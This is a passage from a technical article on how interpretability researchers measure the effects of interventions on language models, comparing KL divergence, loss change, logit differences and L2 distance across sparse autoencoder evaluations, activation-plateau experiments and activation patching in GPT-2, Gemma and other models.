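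Xu then added the Fisher term to this flexible selection, with little further benefit. In the Llama and Qwen models, the combination lowered the loss in only one model at 5%, and in none at 10% or 20%. Minimising logit error on real states can therefore be a good way to compress the unembedding, even though logit distance is a poor way to compare the effects of different changes. Per unit of logit distance, the adapted method still raised the loss more than random removal did in almost every model.

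In *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*, shifting Phi-4-mini's unembedding similarly raised the logit error from rounding but lowered KL. The table breaks down the error by each token's original probability, for a rounding method that gives more weight to frequently active coordinates. The squared error excludes the offset shared by all tokens.

| Original probability of token | Share of probability | Squared logit error, without → with shift | Fisher term, without → with shift |
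|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.01 | 84.8% | 35 → 13 | 0.606 → 0.159 |
| 10⁻⁶ to 0.01 | 15.0% | 10,813 → 5,279 | 0.253 → 0.079 |
| Below 10⁻⁶ | 0.2% | 132,570 → 288,853 | 0.003 → 0.001 |

KL fell from 0.935 to 0.256 nats. Some fall is unsurprising, because the method selects the shift by its KL on separate articles. But in a test, the compressed model also predicted real text better. Its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) fell from 31.65 to 15.40, compared with 11.65 before rounding.

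Xu expects similar problems in interpretability and model editing, but didn't test them. A researcher who ranks components by how far they move the logits might overlook one that writes into the lowest band. An editing method that limits side effects by keeping changes to the representation small would protect least against changes along these directions. The measurements cover only the final hidden state, in models with at most 8 billion parameters and texts of up to 128 tokens. At earlier layers, the rest of the network can amplify or cancel a change before it reaches the unembedding, so other directions may matter most there.

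## Measuring the damage done by sparse autoencoder reconstructions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs an activation $x$, usually from an intermediate layer, using a few active features. Later layers can amplify or cancel the reconstruction's errors, so the distance between $x$ and the reconstruction $\hat x$ does not reliably show how much the model's output is damaged.

A more direct test is to replace $x$ with $\hat x$, run the rest of the model and measure the KL divergence between its original and new predictions. A KL of, say, 0.1 nats is hard to interpret on its own, so the experimenter also moves $x$ the same distance in a random direction and measures KL again. If the SAE's errors did no more harm than random noise, the two values would be about equal.

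### Gurnee's experiment

Wes Gurnee (wesg on LessWrong) ran this test in 2024 on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model whose residual stream has 768 coordinates. Using 16,000 sequences of 128 tokens, Gurnee replaced the activations of one layer at a time, at every position. In the residual stream, the reconstructions produced 2.2 to 4.5 times the KL of random vectors at the same distance from the original activations, and the rise in loss was 2 to 4 times as large. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the KL ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Gurnee had expected a smaller gap there, because an attention output is one layer's contribution, while the residual stream is the sum of the outputs of all earlier layers.

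Several simple explanations for the gap failed. The whole distribution of KL values was higher, so a few extreme cases did not drive the average. SAEs tend to produce vectors that are too short, but correcting the length did not close the gap. When Gurnee replaced the activation at a single position, so that errors at neighbouring positions could not compound, the reconstruction's KL there was still more than twice the random value. The gap varied a lot between contexts. Compared with 500 random vectors at the same position, some reconstructions had a KL near the middle of the range and others had a far higher one.

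The random vectors may have been unusually harmless, which would make the SAE errors that Gurnee called "pathological" look worse by comparison. A random direction spreads its squared length evenly over all 768 dimensions. If later layers relied mainly on 50 of them, only about 6.5% of a random error's squared length would fall in those 50. An SAE's error consists largely of real features that the SAE missed or gave the wrong strength, so a larger share of it probably falls in those dimensions.

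### Three standards of faithfulness

Commenters on Gurnee's post disagreed about how faithful an SAE should be, and each output measure sets a different standard. Loss change reflects only the probability of the token that came next. KL divergence also reflects changes to other likely tokens, and log-probability distance includes changes to unlikely tokens as well.

Suppose the next word after "She poured the milk into the" is "cup". A reconstruction leaves the probability of "cup" at 0.6 but swaps those of "glass", which was at 0.3, and a tail token, "saucepan", which was at two in a million. The loss doesn't change, but KL is 3.6 nats and the raw log-probability distance is 16.9.

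Change C, which doubles the probability of every tail token, has about a hundredth of that KL but nine times the distance. An SAE can use only a limited number of features at once. If researchers trained it to minimise log-probability distance, it would use many of them to reproduce the probabilities of implausible tokens, even if it then failed to distinguish "glass" from "saucepan".

### How loss change relates to KL

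Write $\Delta_t = \log p_t - \log q_t$ for the drop in token $t$'s log-probability. If token $y$ came next, the loss change is $\Delta_y$, and KL is the average drop under the original distribution. Adding and subtracting KL gives

$$\Delta_y = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) + \Big(\Delta_y - \sum_t p_t \Delta_t\Big).$$

The term in brackets is positive if the observed token lost more log-probability than average and negative if it lost less. Its average is zero if the next token is drawn from $p$. Real text comes from some other distribution $r$, so the average is instead $\sum_t (r_t - p_t)\Delta_t$, which can be negative enough to cancel or outweigh the KL divergence.

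Change A, which swaps the probabilities of "cup" and "glass", has a KL of 0.208 nats but can leave the average loss unchanged or even lower it. If people write the two words equally often in this context, the loss rises by 0.69 nats when "cup" appears and falls by the same amount when "glass" appears, so the average change is zero. If people write "glass" with probability 0.6 and "cup" with probability 0.3, the swap corrects the model's mistake and the average loss falls by 0.208 nats.

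The change in loss is easy to confuse with the KL divergence between the two models' outputs, because the loss is itself a KL divergence, from a distribution that gives the observed token a probability of one. The change in loss is the difference between two such divergences, one for each model, and neither uses the original model's probabilities as weights.

On ordinary text, the two measures are often close on average. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* lists both for an SAE with 16,384 features at layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B. Zero ablation, which replaces the activation with zeros, serves as a worst case.

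| Replacement for the activation | KL, in nats | Loss | Loss change | Loss change minus KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.94 | 0 | 0 |
| SAE reconstruction | 0.10 | 3.05 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Zeros | 10.06 | 12.44 | 9.50 | −0.56 |

This close agreement is expected when a model's probabilities roughly match how often tokens occur. That match also explains why Gurnee found similar gaps in KL and loss.

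Loss change is noisier than KL, however. For small changes, the variance of $\Delta_y$ at a position is about twice the KL. If the KL is 0.1 nats, the standard deviation is about 0.45, more than four times the mean. Reducing the standard error of the average to 1% of the KL takes about 200,000 independent positions. KL avoids this noise because it averages over every possible next token, though it still varies between positions.

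### Loss recovered

SAE papers often convert the loss change into a score called loss recovered. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests that they applied to more than 200 SAEs, define it as

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0},$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the original loss, $H^*$ is the loss with the reconstruction and $H_0$ is the loss under zero ablation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and replacing the activation with zeros scores 0. The suite also has a KL score, which *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives as one minus the ratio of the SAE's KL to the KL under zero ablation.

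Both scores are 0.99 for the Gemma SAE in the table, but they are hard to interpret because zero ablation does so much damage. The zero-ablation loss of 12.44 is about what a uniform guess over Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens would give. An SAE with three times the KL would still have a KL score of 0.97. Raw KL and loss values are therefore more informative for comparing good SAEs, and a random vector of the same length is a much stricter reference point than zeros.

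Loss recovered also inherits the blind spot of loss change. In the "saucepan" example, it would be a perfect 1.

### A more realistic baseline

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated Gurnee's comparison using random directions that resemble the model's own activations. An earlier baseline had moved the original activation towards another activation. This subtracts part of the original and so erases some information about the current text, which an SAE's error doesn't necessarily do.

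Their replacement uses the difference between two activations unrelated to the current text. In the "real mixture" version, both activations come from other texts. In the "covariance-matched mixture" version, both come from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. If activations are sums of feature directions, as is commonly assumed, such a difference is a combination of real features.

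Lee and Heimersheim used about 2 million tokens and perturbation lengths from 0 to 101 at layer 6, where two real activations are 81.6 apart on average. The mixtures changed the predictions much more than directions drawn uniformly from the whole space did. The two kinds of mixture had nearly the same effect, so matching the covariance seems to capture most of what makes real directions different.

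| Replacement at the same distance from the original activation | Average KL relative to the SAE reconstruction |
|---|---|
| Evenly drawn random direction | Much lower, as Gurnee found |
| Covariance-matched mixture, layer 6 | Nearly the same for most SAEs |
| Covariance-matched mixture, other layers | Higher in some layers and lower in others |

Researchers who repeated Gurnee's measurements got the same results, but found that most of the gap between reconstruction errors and random vectors came from the choice of random vector. They concluded that the errors were no longer pathologically large, but couldn't explain why the comparison still varied between layers.

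The new baseline is a fair test of whether SAE errors are unusually harmful, but matching it is only weak evidence that they are harmless. An error that does as much damage as a mixture of the same length is about as harmful as a shift towards the features of unrelated texts, and one would hope that an SAE designed to preserve what matters would do better.

Daniel (2024), the longer online account of these experiments, also measured the Euclidean distance between the original and perturbed residual streams after layer 11, the model's last. This distance is taken before the final normalisation and unembedding, so it isn't a log-probability distance, but like one, it isn't weighted by token probability. At layer 6, directions that subtracted the original activation had a larger effect than mixtures under both KL and Euclidean distance. At layer 2, the gap remained in KL but almost disappeared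 in Euclidean distance. The case for replacing the older baseline therefore depends partly on the measure.

### Training SAEs on KL

Most SAEs are trained to minimise the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat x$, with a penalty or limit on the number of active features. If KL is the better measure of damage, one could train on it directly. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) did this in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. They passed each reconstruction through the rest of the model and adjusted the SAE to reduce the KL between the original and resulting outputs. They called the result an end-to-end SAE.

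With the same number of active features, these SAEs raised GPT-2 small's loss by less than 45% of the amount that ordinary SAEs did, but they took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train. The table compares three SAEs at layer 6 that change the loss by similar amounts.

| Training objective | Active features per token | Loss change, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Squared reconstruction error | 69.4 | 0.145 |
| KL | 27.5 | 0.144 |
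| KL and squared error in later layers | 36.8 | 0.125 |

The SAE trained on KL alone had much larger reconstruction errors in every later layer than the ordinary SAE, even though the two had similar effects on the loss. Braun and colleagues worried that the model was reaching nearly the same prediction through different computations. This is possible because a small KL only loosely constrains the model's internal state, and training on KL alone doesn't penalize other changes. Adding the squared error in later layers to the objective mostly fixed the problem while keeping most of the gain.

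Daniel's two measures gave different results for these end-to-end SAEs. Daniel extended their error directions to different lengths and ranked SAEs with different numbers of active features by the damage they did at each length. Under KL, the ranking reversed between short and long lengths. Under the last-layer distance, this reversal disappeared for the SAEs trained on KL alone. Daniel suspected that training had caused the reversal, because an SAE trained on KL learns to make errors that barely raise KL, at least near the lengths that occur in training. The reconstructions of these SAEs were indeed farther from the original activations than those of ordinary SAEs, but had a much lower KL.

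KL is less useful as an independent check on an SAE that was trained to minimise it. An unweighted log-probability distance, or the error in later layers, can reveal changes that the training objective did not penalise, although some of those changes may not matter.

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, got most of the benefit of end-to-end training with less compute. The SAE trains on squared error as usual, then on a mixture of KL and squared error for the last 25 million tokens. This reduced the loss gap by 20% to 50% and usually matched or beat full end-to-end training. The squared error was 50 to 1,000 times as large as the KL, so Karvonen rescaled the KL in every batch to give the two equal weight. Training on KL alone in the final stage gave almost the same loss but a much higher squared error.

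A very small adjustment to the SAE's weights produced more than half of the improvement, which suggests that ordinary SAEs share a simple, correctable error. Other methods seem to correct the same error. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adjusts the language model to suit a fixed SAE, and Karvonen found that combining this method with the short KL stage added little.

A lower KL did not reliably make the features more useful. On SAEBench, the short KL fine-tuning stage improved some scores and worsened others. SAEs trained end to end from the start had a similar loss to the fine-tuned ones but did notably worse on several tests of whether features correspond to separate concepts. Karvonen points out that these tests may favour tidy features over the ones the model uses.

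### A reconstruction with a lower loss than the original

In ordinary SAEs, loss change and KL usually rise together. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where the two measures moved in opposite directions. Its SAE, trained on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, chooses which layer to reconstruct for each token by how strongly that layer's activation affects the prediction.

| SAE | KL, as reported | Loss change, in nats |
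|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE with a fixed number of active features | 109 | +0.10 |
| ScopeSAE | 495 | −0.20 |
| ScopeSAE after training its decoder partly on KL | 98 | +0.07 |

The KL values are presumably sums over texts of 512 tokens. If so, ScopeSAE's KL is about 0.97 nats per token and the ordinary SAE's is about 0.21. For ScopeSAE's loss to fall by 0.20 nats, the bracketed term in the identity must then average about −1.17. This would mean that the log-probability of the actual next tokens rose by 0.20 nats on average, while that of tokens drawn from the original model fell by about 0.97.

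Using the true next token to choose the layer could have leaked the answer. Zeng and colleagues tested this by using the model's own top prediction instead, and the loss still fell by 0.206. They attribute the high KL to sharper predictions that favour the correct token and argue that it doesn't indicate a bad reconstruction.

Sharper predictions would raise KL, but they may not account for all of it. Change A can lower the loss by 0.208 nats with a KL of only 0.208, if people do prefer "glass". Some of ScopeSAE's KL could come from changes that don't make the correct token more likely. Even if every change were an improvement, the reconstruction would represent a better predictor than the model under study. For explaining that model, including its mistakes, the version trained partly on KL is more faithful, although its loss is higher.

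### Current scores and their noise

Squared error remains the usual training objective. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*, for example, gives it as the training loss for transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. For scoring, most recent papers use some combination of squared error, the language model's loss and KL. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) uses the loss score and explained variance, the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction preserves, but not KL. *C²R* (2026) puts the SAE's distribution first in its KL score, which makes it a reverse KL, so its scores aren't directly comparable with SAEBench's. None of these works uses log-probability distance or logit error as a headline score.

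Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured how well SAEBench's scores distinguish one SAE from another. Chanin trained four deliberately different SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and divided the spread between their average scores by the fluctuation from one training checkpoint to the next. The ratio was 14.2 for squared error, 10.4 for KL and 8.4 for loss. The scores for interpretability and separate concepts had lower ratios, from 0.7 to 6.6. KL's advantage over loss may come from averaging over all possible next tokens, though four SAEs are limited evidence.

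Some differences on those other tests are too small to be reliable. One test removes the features tied to a concept and checks whether performance drops more for that concept's classifier than for classifiers of other concepts. With 50 features removed, five runs on the same SAE with different random seeds gave an average score of 0.094. Chanin calculated that two single-run scores would have to differ by at least 0.083 for the difference to be reliable.

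Repeating a measurement shows how noisy it is, but not whether a good score is easy to achieve. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs in which either the feature directions or the activation patterns had to stay at or near their random starting values. These SAEs had an explained variance of 0.79, compared with 0.85 for fully trained SAEs, and an interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90.

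An experiment that scored SAEs by log-probability distance would need a similar control, such as mixtures of equal length. It would also need logits precise enough that rounding doesn't dominate the distance.

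## Reading response curves as a perturbation grows

The SAE comparisons mostly measured the effect of an error at one length. Increasing a perturbation step by step and plotting the change in the output gives a response curve, whose shape may indicate how the model handles small errors. The shape also depends on the measure. KL divergence starts out flat even when the logits change at a constant rate, so a flat start to a KL curve doesn't show that the model resisted the perturbation.

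### The plateau in GPT-2

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) perturbed the residual stream of GPT-2 small after the first layer, at the last position of a ten-token text. In one version, they added a growing multiple of a random direction. In the other, they rotated the activation towards a random direction while keeping its length fixed, and used the angle as the size of the perturbation.

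For activations from real text, KL barely changed until the perturbation angle reached about 40°, then rose sharply. The flat stretch is called an activation plateau. KL rose almost immediately when the starting activation was artificial, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real ones.

They had expected this from the theory of superposition, in which a model represents more features than its activations have coordinates, so the feature directions overlap. Each active feature then slightly disturbs the others, and the model needs some way to suppress the disturbance. A random push changes many features slightly, so the model might suppress it too, but a push concentrated on a few features should stop being suppressed at a smaller size. To test this, they pushed real activations towards other real activations, and the plateau did end at a smaller push than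 for random directions. Heimersheim later became less confident in this second result because of the flaw in the baseline that Lee and Heimersheim corrected.

In the comments on the post, Lawrence Chan argued that plateaus don't require superposition. If a model behaves correctly on real text, and the correct behaviour rarely depends on small variations in the input, its output has to be stable around real activations. Nothing in training requires the same stability around artificial activations. Heimersheim and Mendel agreed that their results couldn't test for superposition, but replied that Chan's argument doesn't explain how the model achieves that stability.

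### The shape that KL produces by itself

Suppose a perturbation of strength $\alpha$ changes each logit by $\alpha\delta_t$, so that the logits move in a straight line. The centred logit distance then grows in proportion to $\alpha$. The slope of KL is

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t q_t\,\delta_t - \sum_t p_t\,\delta_t,$$

which is the average of $\delta_t$ under the perturbed distribution minus its average under the original. At $\alpha = 0$ the two distributions are the same, so the slope is zero and KL starts as a quadratic, the Fisher term. As $\alpha$ grows, probability moves to the tokens with the largest $\delta_t$. The slope rises towards a fixed limit, and the curve becomes nearly straight.

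A prediction with only two tokens shows both stages. The original probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and the perturbation lowers the log-odds of the first token against the second.

| Log-odds lowered by | Probability of first token | Centred distance | KL, in nats | Square root of KL | Reverse KL, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.768 | 0.71 | 0.059 | 0.24 | 0.073 |
| 2 | 0.549 | 1.41 | 0.294 | 0.54 | 0.408 |
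| 4 | 0.142 | 2.83 | 1.45 | 1.20 | 1.58 |
| 8 | 0.003 | 5.66 | 4.90 | 2.21 | 2.28 |

The first unit of change in the log-odds adds 0.06 nats of KL. Between 4 and 8 units, each unit adds 0.86 nats on average, close to the limit of 0.9. The plot shows a short plateau followed by a steep rise, although the log-odds changed at the same rate throughout. Lee and Heimersheim likewise describe their KL curves for GPT-2 as a plateau followed by a more linear increase.

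KL is roughly quadratic for small changes in log-odds, so its square root is roughly linear. In the table, the square root divided by the change in log-odds stays between 0.24 and 0.30. For much larger changes, KL itself becomes roughly linear, so the curve of its square root flattens.

If the logits move in a straight line, forward KL can't level off once it has started to rise, because its second derivative is the variance of $\delta_t$ under the perturbed distribution, which is never negative. Reverse KL can level off because its slope is $\alpha$ times that same variance (*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, 2026), and the variance approaches zero as one token takes nearly all the probability. In the example, reverse KL approaches ln 10, about 2.30 nats, so a steady change in the logits produces a complete step that is flat at both ends.

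The probability of a single token can also rise and then fall along a straight path. It rises while the token's $\delta_t$ is above the current average and falls once the average, which keeps increasing, passes it. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove for a simplified model that most tokens follow this pattern, and test their predictions on eleven language models. A peak in one token's curve is therefore not evidence that the model has begun to compute something different.

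The length of a KL plateau also depends on how confident the original prediction was. Heimersheim and Mendel sometimes recorded the point at which KL passed 0.5 nats. In the two-token example, KL reaches that threshold when the log-odds have fallen by 2.5. If the first token had started at 0.999 instead of 0.9, the log-odds would have to fall by 6.5, making the plateau 2.6 times as long even with no error correction. This could distort a comparison between real and artificial starting activations if the real ones give more confident predictions. However, Heimersheim and Mendel also found a difference between the two when they measured the L2 distance between late-layer activations, which doesn't depend on confidence in this way.

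### Switching to distance in the last layer

Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, perturbed activations in a straight line just before the unembedding. No layers remain at that point to correct the perturbation, but KL still gave a step-like curve. They suspected that the step was an artefact of KL or the softmax. The final normalisation could also cause some of the shape if it acts after the perturbation, because the normalised state approaches the direction of the added vector as that vector grows, and the logits stop changing.

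The paper's main results instead use the L2 distance between the original and perturbed residual streams after the last layer. These curves usually began with a gentle slope rather than a flat section. This fits the algebra, since squaring a small, steadily growing distance gives a curve that looks flat at first.

In one experiment, researchers pushed activations from the first layer of GPT-2 small towards four kinds of target, 1,000 times each, and recorded the perturbation length at which the response curve was steepest. Two of the targets were synthetic activations built from SAE features. One matched only how often a real activation's features are active, while the other also matched the angles between those features.

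| Target of the push | Mean length at steepest point, last-layer L2 | Same, KL |
|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 20.6 | 22.8 |
| SAE features, matched for frequency and angles | 21.7 | 24.4 |
| SAE features, matched for frequency | 24.8 | 27.4 |
| Random activation | 26.2 | 29.3 |

Both measures put the targets in the same order, and the steepest point comes 10% to 12% later under KL for every target. Giglemiani and colleagues suggest that the output distribution is more robust to noise than the last layer's activations. But squaring alone would also delay the steepest point in any measure that behaves like a squared distance, because the square of a rising curve is still getting steeper where the curve itself is steepest.

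They also tested for plateaus around the synthetic activations, using only L2 distance. Real activations had the longest plateaus. The plateaus around the better synthetic activations were about as long as those around random ones, even though the two kinds had behaved very differently as targets. Combining plausible SAE features therefore doesn't reproduce everything that makes a real activation stable.

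### Evidence that the network also makes plateaus

Heimersheim and Mendel had considered whether the plateau might come from the normalisation, unembedding or softmax. In their reply to Chan, they reported that the difference between real and random disappeared when they perturbed the 12th layer instead of the 2nd. The conversion to probabilities still took place, so if it had created the difference, the difference should have remained. The intermediate layers must therefore contribute to it. This is compatible with the result of Giglemiani and colleagues, because KL can bend every curve while the earlier layers determine how the curves differ.

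Distances that involve no softmax give stronger evidence. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues studied Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024). They gradually moved the activation after the first layer from its value for one prompt to its value for another, and measured L2 distance after the last layer. For the prompts "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the curve was flat, then jumped, then became flat again. The difference between the logits of the two prompts' top predictions followed a similar curve.

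Randomly initialised models gave nearly straight curves. The curves became sharper with training and were sharper in larger models. The architecture and the measure were the same before and after training, so neither alone can explain the jump. Prompts with similar meanings, such as those ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", also gave nearly straight curves. However, each curve shows distance as a fraction of its final value, so it doesn't show how far the output moved in absolute terms.

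Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, measured the logits of GPT-2 Large directly. They divided the perturbed logits' distance from the first prompt's logits by the sum of their distances from both prompts' logits. For some pairs of prompts, this ratio had clear plateaus. It would have risen linearly from 0 to 1 if the logits had moved linearly from the first prompt's to the second's.

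The plateaus became flatter and the jump between them sharper when there were more layers between the perturbation and the measurement. Shinkle and Heimersheim then held parts of the model fixed at their average output along the path. Fixing the MLP blocks, which process each token position separately, removed the plateaus completely, while fixing the attention blocks, which move information between positions, made little difference. A version of the model without layer normalisation gave almost the same curves as the original, so normalisation isn't necessary for plateaus.

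Averaging can hide such jumps. If each curve jumps sharply at a different point, their mean rises gradually. Lee and Heimersheim, who plotted mean KL, acknowledge that the mean may oversimplify the individual curves.

### Contrastive directions in newer models

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, revisited which directions end a plateau soonest. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-9B and three other models. Their main candidates for features were contrastive directions. For gender, for example, they averaged the difference between activations for matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home".

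They tested whether each of these directions was more sensitive than a mixture of two, since a direction can be more sensitive than random ones without being a feature. They rotated early activations towards each of two directions and towards mixtures of them, and recorded the angle at which the response passed a threshold. They then fitted an exponent to these angles. An exponent of 2 means that, after adjusting for how sensitive each direction is, a mixture ends the plateau at the same perturbation size as a single direction. A higher exponent means that a mixture needs a larger perturbation.

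| Type of direction, in Gemma-2-9B | Mean exponent |
|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 |
| SAE features | 2.28 |
| Directions optimised for a large downstream effect | 2.21 |
| Averaged differences between unrelated activations | 2.05 |
| Principal components of the activations | 2.03 |
| Random | 2.03 |

The contrastive result held in all six models, but the effect is small. If two directions are equally sensitive, an even mixture needs a push (measured by the sine of the angle) $2^{1/2 - 1/x}$ times as large as either direction alone, where $x$ is the exponent. For the median contrastive exponent of 2.30, the push is about 5% larger. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think the true figure may be higher, because contrastive directions only approximate the model's features. In a toy network with known features, the exponent was 3 to 3.4, and it fell towards 2 as they rotated the directions away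 from the features.

The choice of measure affects the exponent less than it affects the shape of the curve. The exponent depends only on the points where the response reaches a threshold. Squaring both the response and the threshold doesn't move those points, so KL's quadratic start can't create an exponent above 2. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mainly used L2 distance in the second-to-last layer, but they also found exponents above 2 for contrastive directions under KL and cosine distance.

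Under KL, the most responsive directions were up to 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive ones, so with a single threshold, some directions crossed it at tiny angles and others never reached it. The final method gave each pair of directions its own threshold, equal to half the smaller of their two maximum responses.

An exponent above 2 doesn't prove that a direction is a feature. In preliminary searches for directions with high exponents, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found some that didn't otherwise behave like features. They also note that plateaus might come from a general robustness that pulls activations back towards typical values, without correcting individual features.

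### Changes that late-layer distance counts but the output ignores

L2 distance between activations avoids the softmax, but it includes changes that don't affect the prediction. If a perturbation doubled every coordinate of the final residual stream, the distance would equal the length of the original vector, but the final normalisation would divide out the change and the prediction would stay the same.

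Some directions also have little effect on the output after normalisation, such as the effective null space that Stolfo and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) describes a more extreme case from Cancedda's work, in which the hidden state at the first token lies almost entirely within the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least. L2 distance gives a change along these directions the same weight as an equally long change that turns "cup" into "glass".

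At earlier layers, the share of unused directions may be much larger. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) approximates the effect of an activation on the logits as a linear map, and estimates the map's effective rank at 57 for a Llama model and 139 for a Qwen model. Activations in these models typically have thousands of coordinates, so most directions would barely affect the output. But the approximation only describes small changes, so a direction that has no effect on the plateau may have a large effect beyond it.

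L2 distance can also understate a change that matters. Xu's changes along the lowest singular directions produced much higher KL than random changes of the same length, but L2 distance at the final normalised state would have been the same for both.

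## Choosing components to patch and directions to steer

Many interventions aim at a particular change in the output. A researcher may want to find the components that make a model answer "Paris", or a vector that changes the tense of its verbs. The score for such an experiment has to separate the intended change from the intervention's other effects, and neither KL divergence nor log-probability distance does this by itself.

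### Four scores for a patch

Swapping activations between the milk and wine sentences, as in the first example of an intervention, is called activation patching. The researcher saves activations from the milk sentence (the clean prompt). She then copies them, one component at a time, into a run on the wine sentence (the corrupted prompt) to find which components move the prediction towards the clean prompt's prediction.

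There are four common ways to measure that movement. Two of them are the rise in the probability of the clean answer, "cup", and the rise in its log-probability. A third is the rise in the logit difference, which is the logit of "cup" minus the logit of the wrong answer, "glass". The fourth is the fall in KL from the clean prediction. If $p$ is the clean prediction, $q$ the corrupted one and $q'$ the patched one, this fall is

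$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q') = \sum_t p_t\,(\log q'_t - \log q_t).$$

The KL score is therefore the average rise in log-probability over tokens drawn from the clean run's output distribution. If the clean run gave "cup" a probability of 1, the KL score would equal the log-probability score.

The logit difference is the log-odds of the two answers, so the normaliser has no effect on it. KL and centred distance both spread their weight over all pairs of tokens, but a logit difference puts all its weight on one pair that the researcher chooses, and it keeps the sign of the change. Of the three changes to the milk prediction, only change A affects this logit difference, because it swaps "cup" and "glass", while B and C alter only the logits of tail tokens.

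Suppose the model's prediction for the wine sentence is 0.05 for "cup", 0.85 for "glass" and 0.1 for the tail. The clean prediction is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, as before. The table lists scores for three possible patches, where a positive score means the patch moves the prediction towards the clean answer.

| Effect of the patch | Probability | Log-probability | Logit difference | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
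| Raises the logit of "cup" by 2 | 0.230 | 1.72 | 2.00 | 0.92 |
| Raises the logits of "cup" and "glass" by 2 | 0.005 | 0.09 | 0 | −0.11 |
| Halves every difference between logits | −0.047 | −2.78 | 1.42 | −2.70 |

The second patch promotes vessels in general, regardless of the drink. It leaves the logit difference unchanged, but its KL score is slightly negative because it takes probability from the tail. The third patch damages the model. It leaves "cup" with a probability of 0.003, yet moves the logit difference 40% of the way to its clean value.

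Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn about this kind of false positive. In a corrupted run, the model is usually confident in the wrong answer, so anything that flattens the prediction narrows the gap between the two answers. They advise checking each answer's logit or log-probability separately.

They still trust the logit difference most when scores disagree, partly because each component adds a vector to the residual stream, which, apart from the final normalisation, adds a fixed amount to the logit difference. The same addition can change a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value. Log-probability has a milder version of this problem. If the answer's probability rises from 0.99 to 0.999, its log-probability rises by only 0.009, although its log-odds against all other tokens rise by 2.3.

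### What the scores found in GPT-2

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) tested how much the choice of score matters by comparing probability, logit difference and KL divergence. The models it used had up to 6 billion parameters and are small and old by current standards.

Kevin Meng and colleagues proposed in 2022 that GPT-2 XL retrieves a fact about a subject mainly in its middle MLP blocks, at the subject's last token. In an experiment on factual recall, Zhang and Nanda patched five neighbouring MLP blocks at a time, using 145 pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". They added up the effects at the last subject token and divided the total by the effects at the middle subject tokens.

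| How they corrupted the subject | Ratio under probability | Ratio under logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced it with another subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Added random noise to its embeddings | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When effects are measured by probability, the last token looks far more important than the middle ones. When they are measured by logit difference, it looks only slightly more important if the subject is replaced, and less important if noise is added. This may be because probability depends exponentially on the logits, which Heimersheim and Nanda note can make patching plots look too sharp.

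In a second experiment, Zhang and Nanda looked for attention heads, the separate units inside an attention block. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", GPT-2 small tends to predict "Mary". Earlier work had identified the heads involved, including two that work against the right answer, 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10, counting layers from zero) and 11.10. They corrupted the second "John", patched each head in turn, and counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean.

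| Corruption | Score | Heads that helped | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped name | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Swapped name | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Swapped name | KL | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
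| Noise | KL | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

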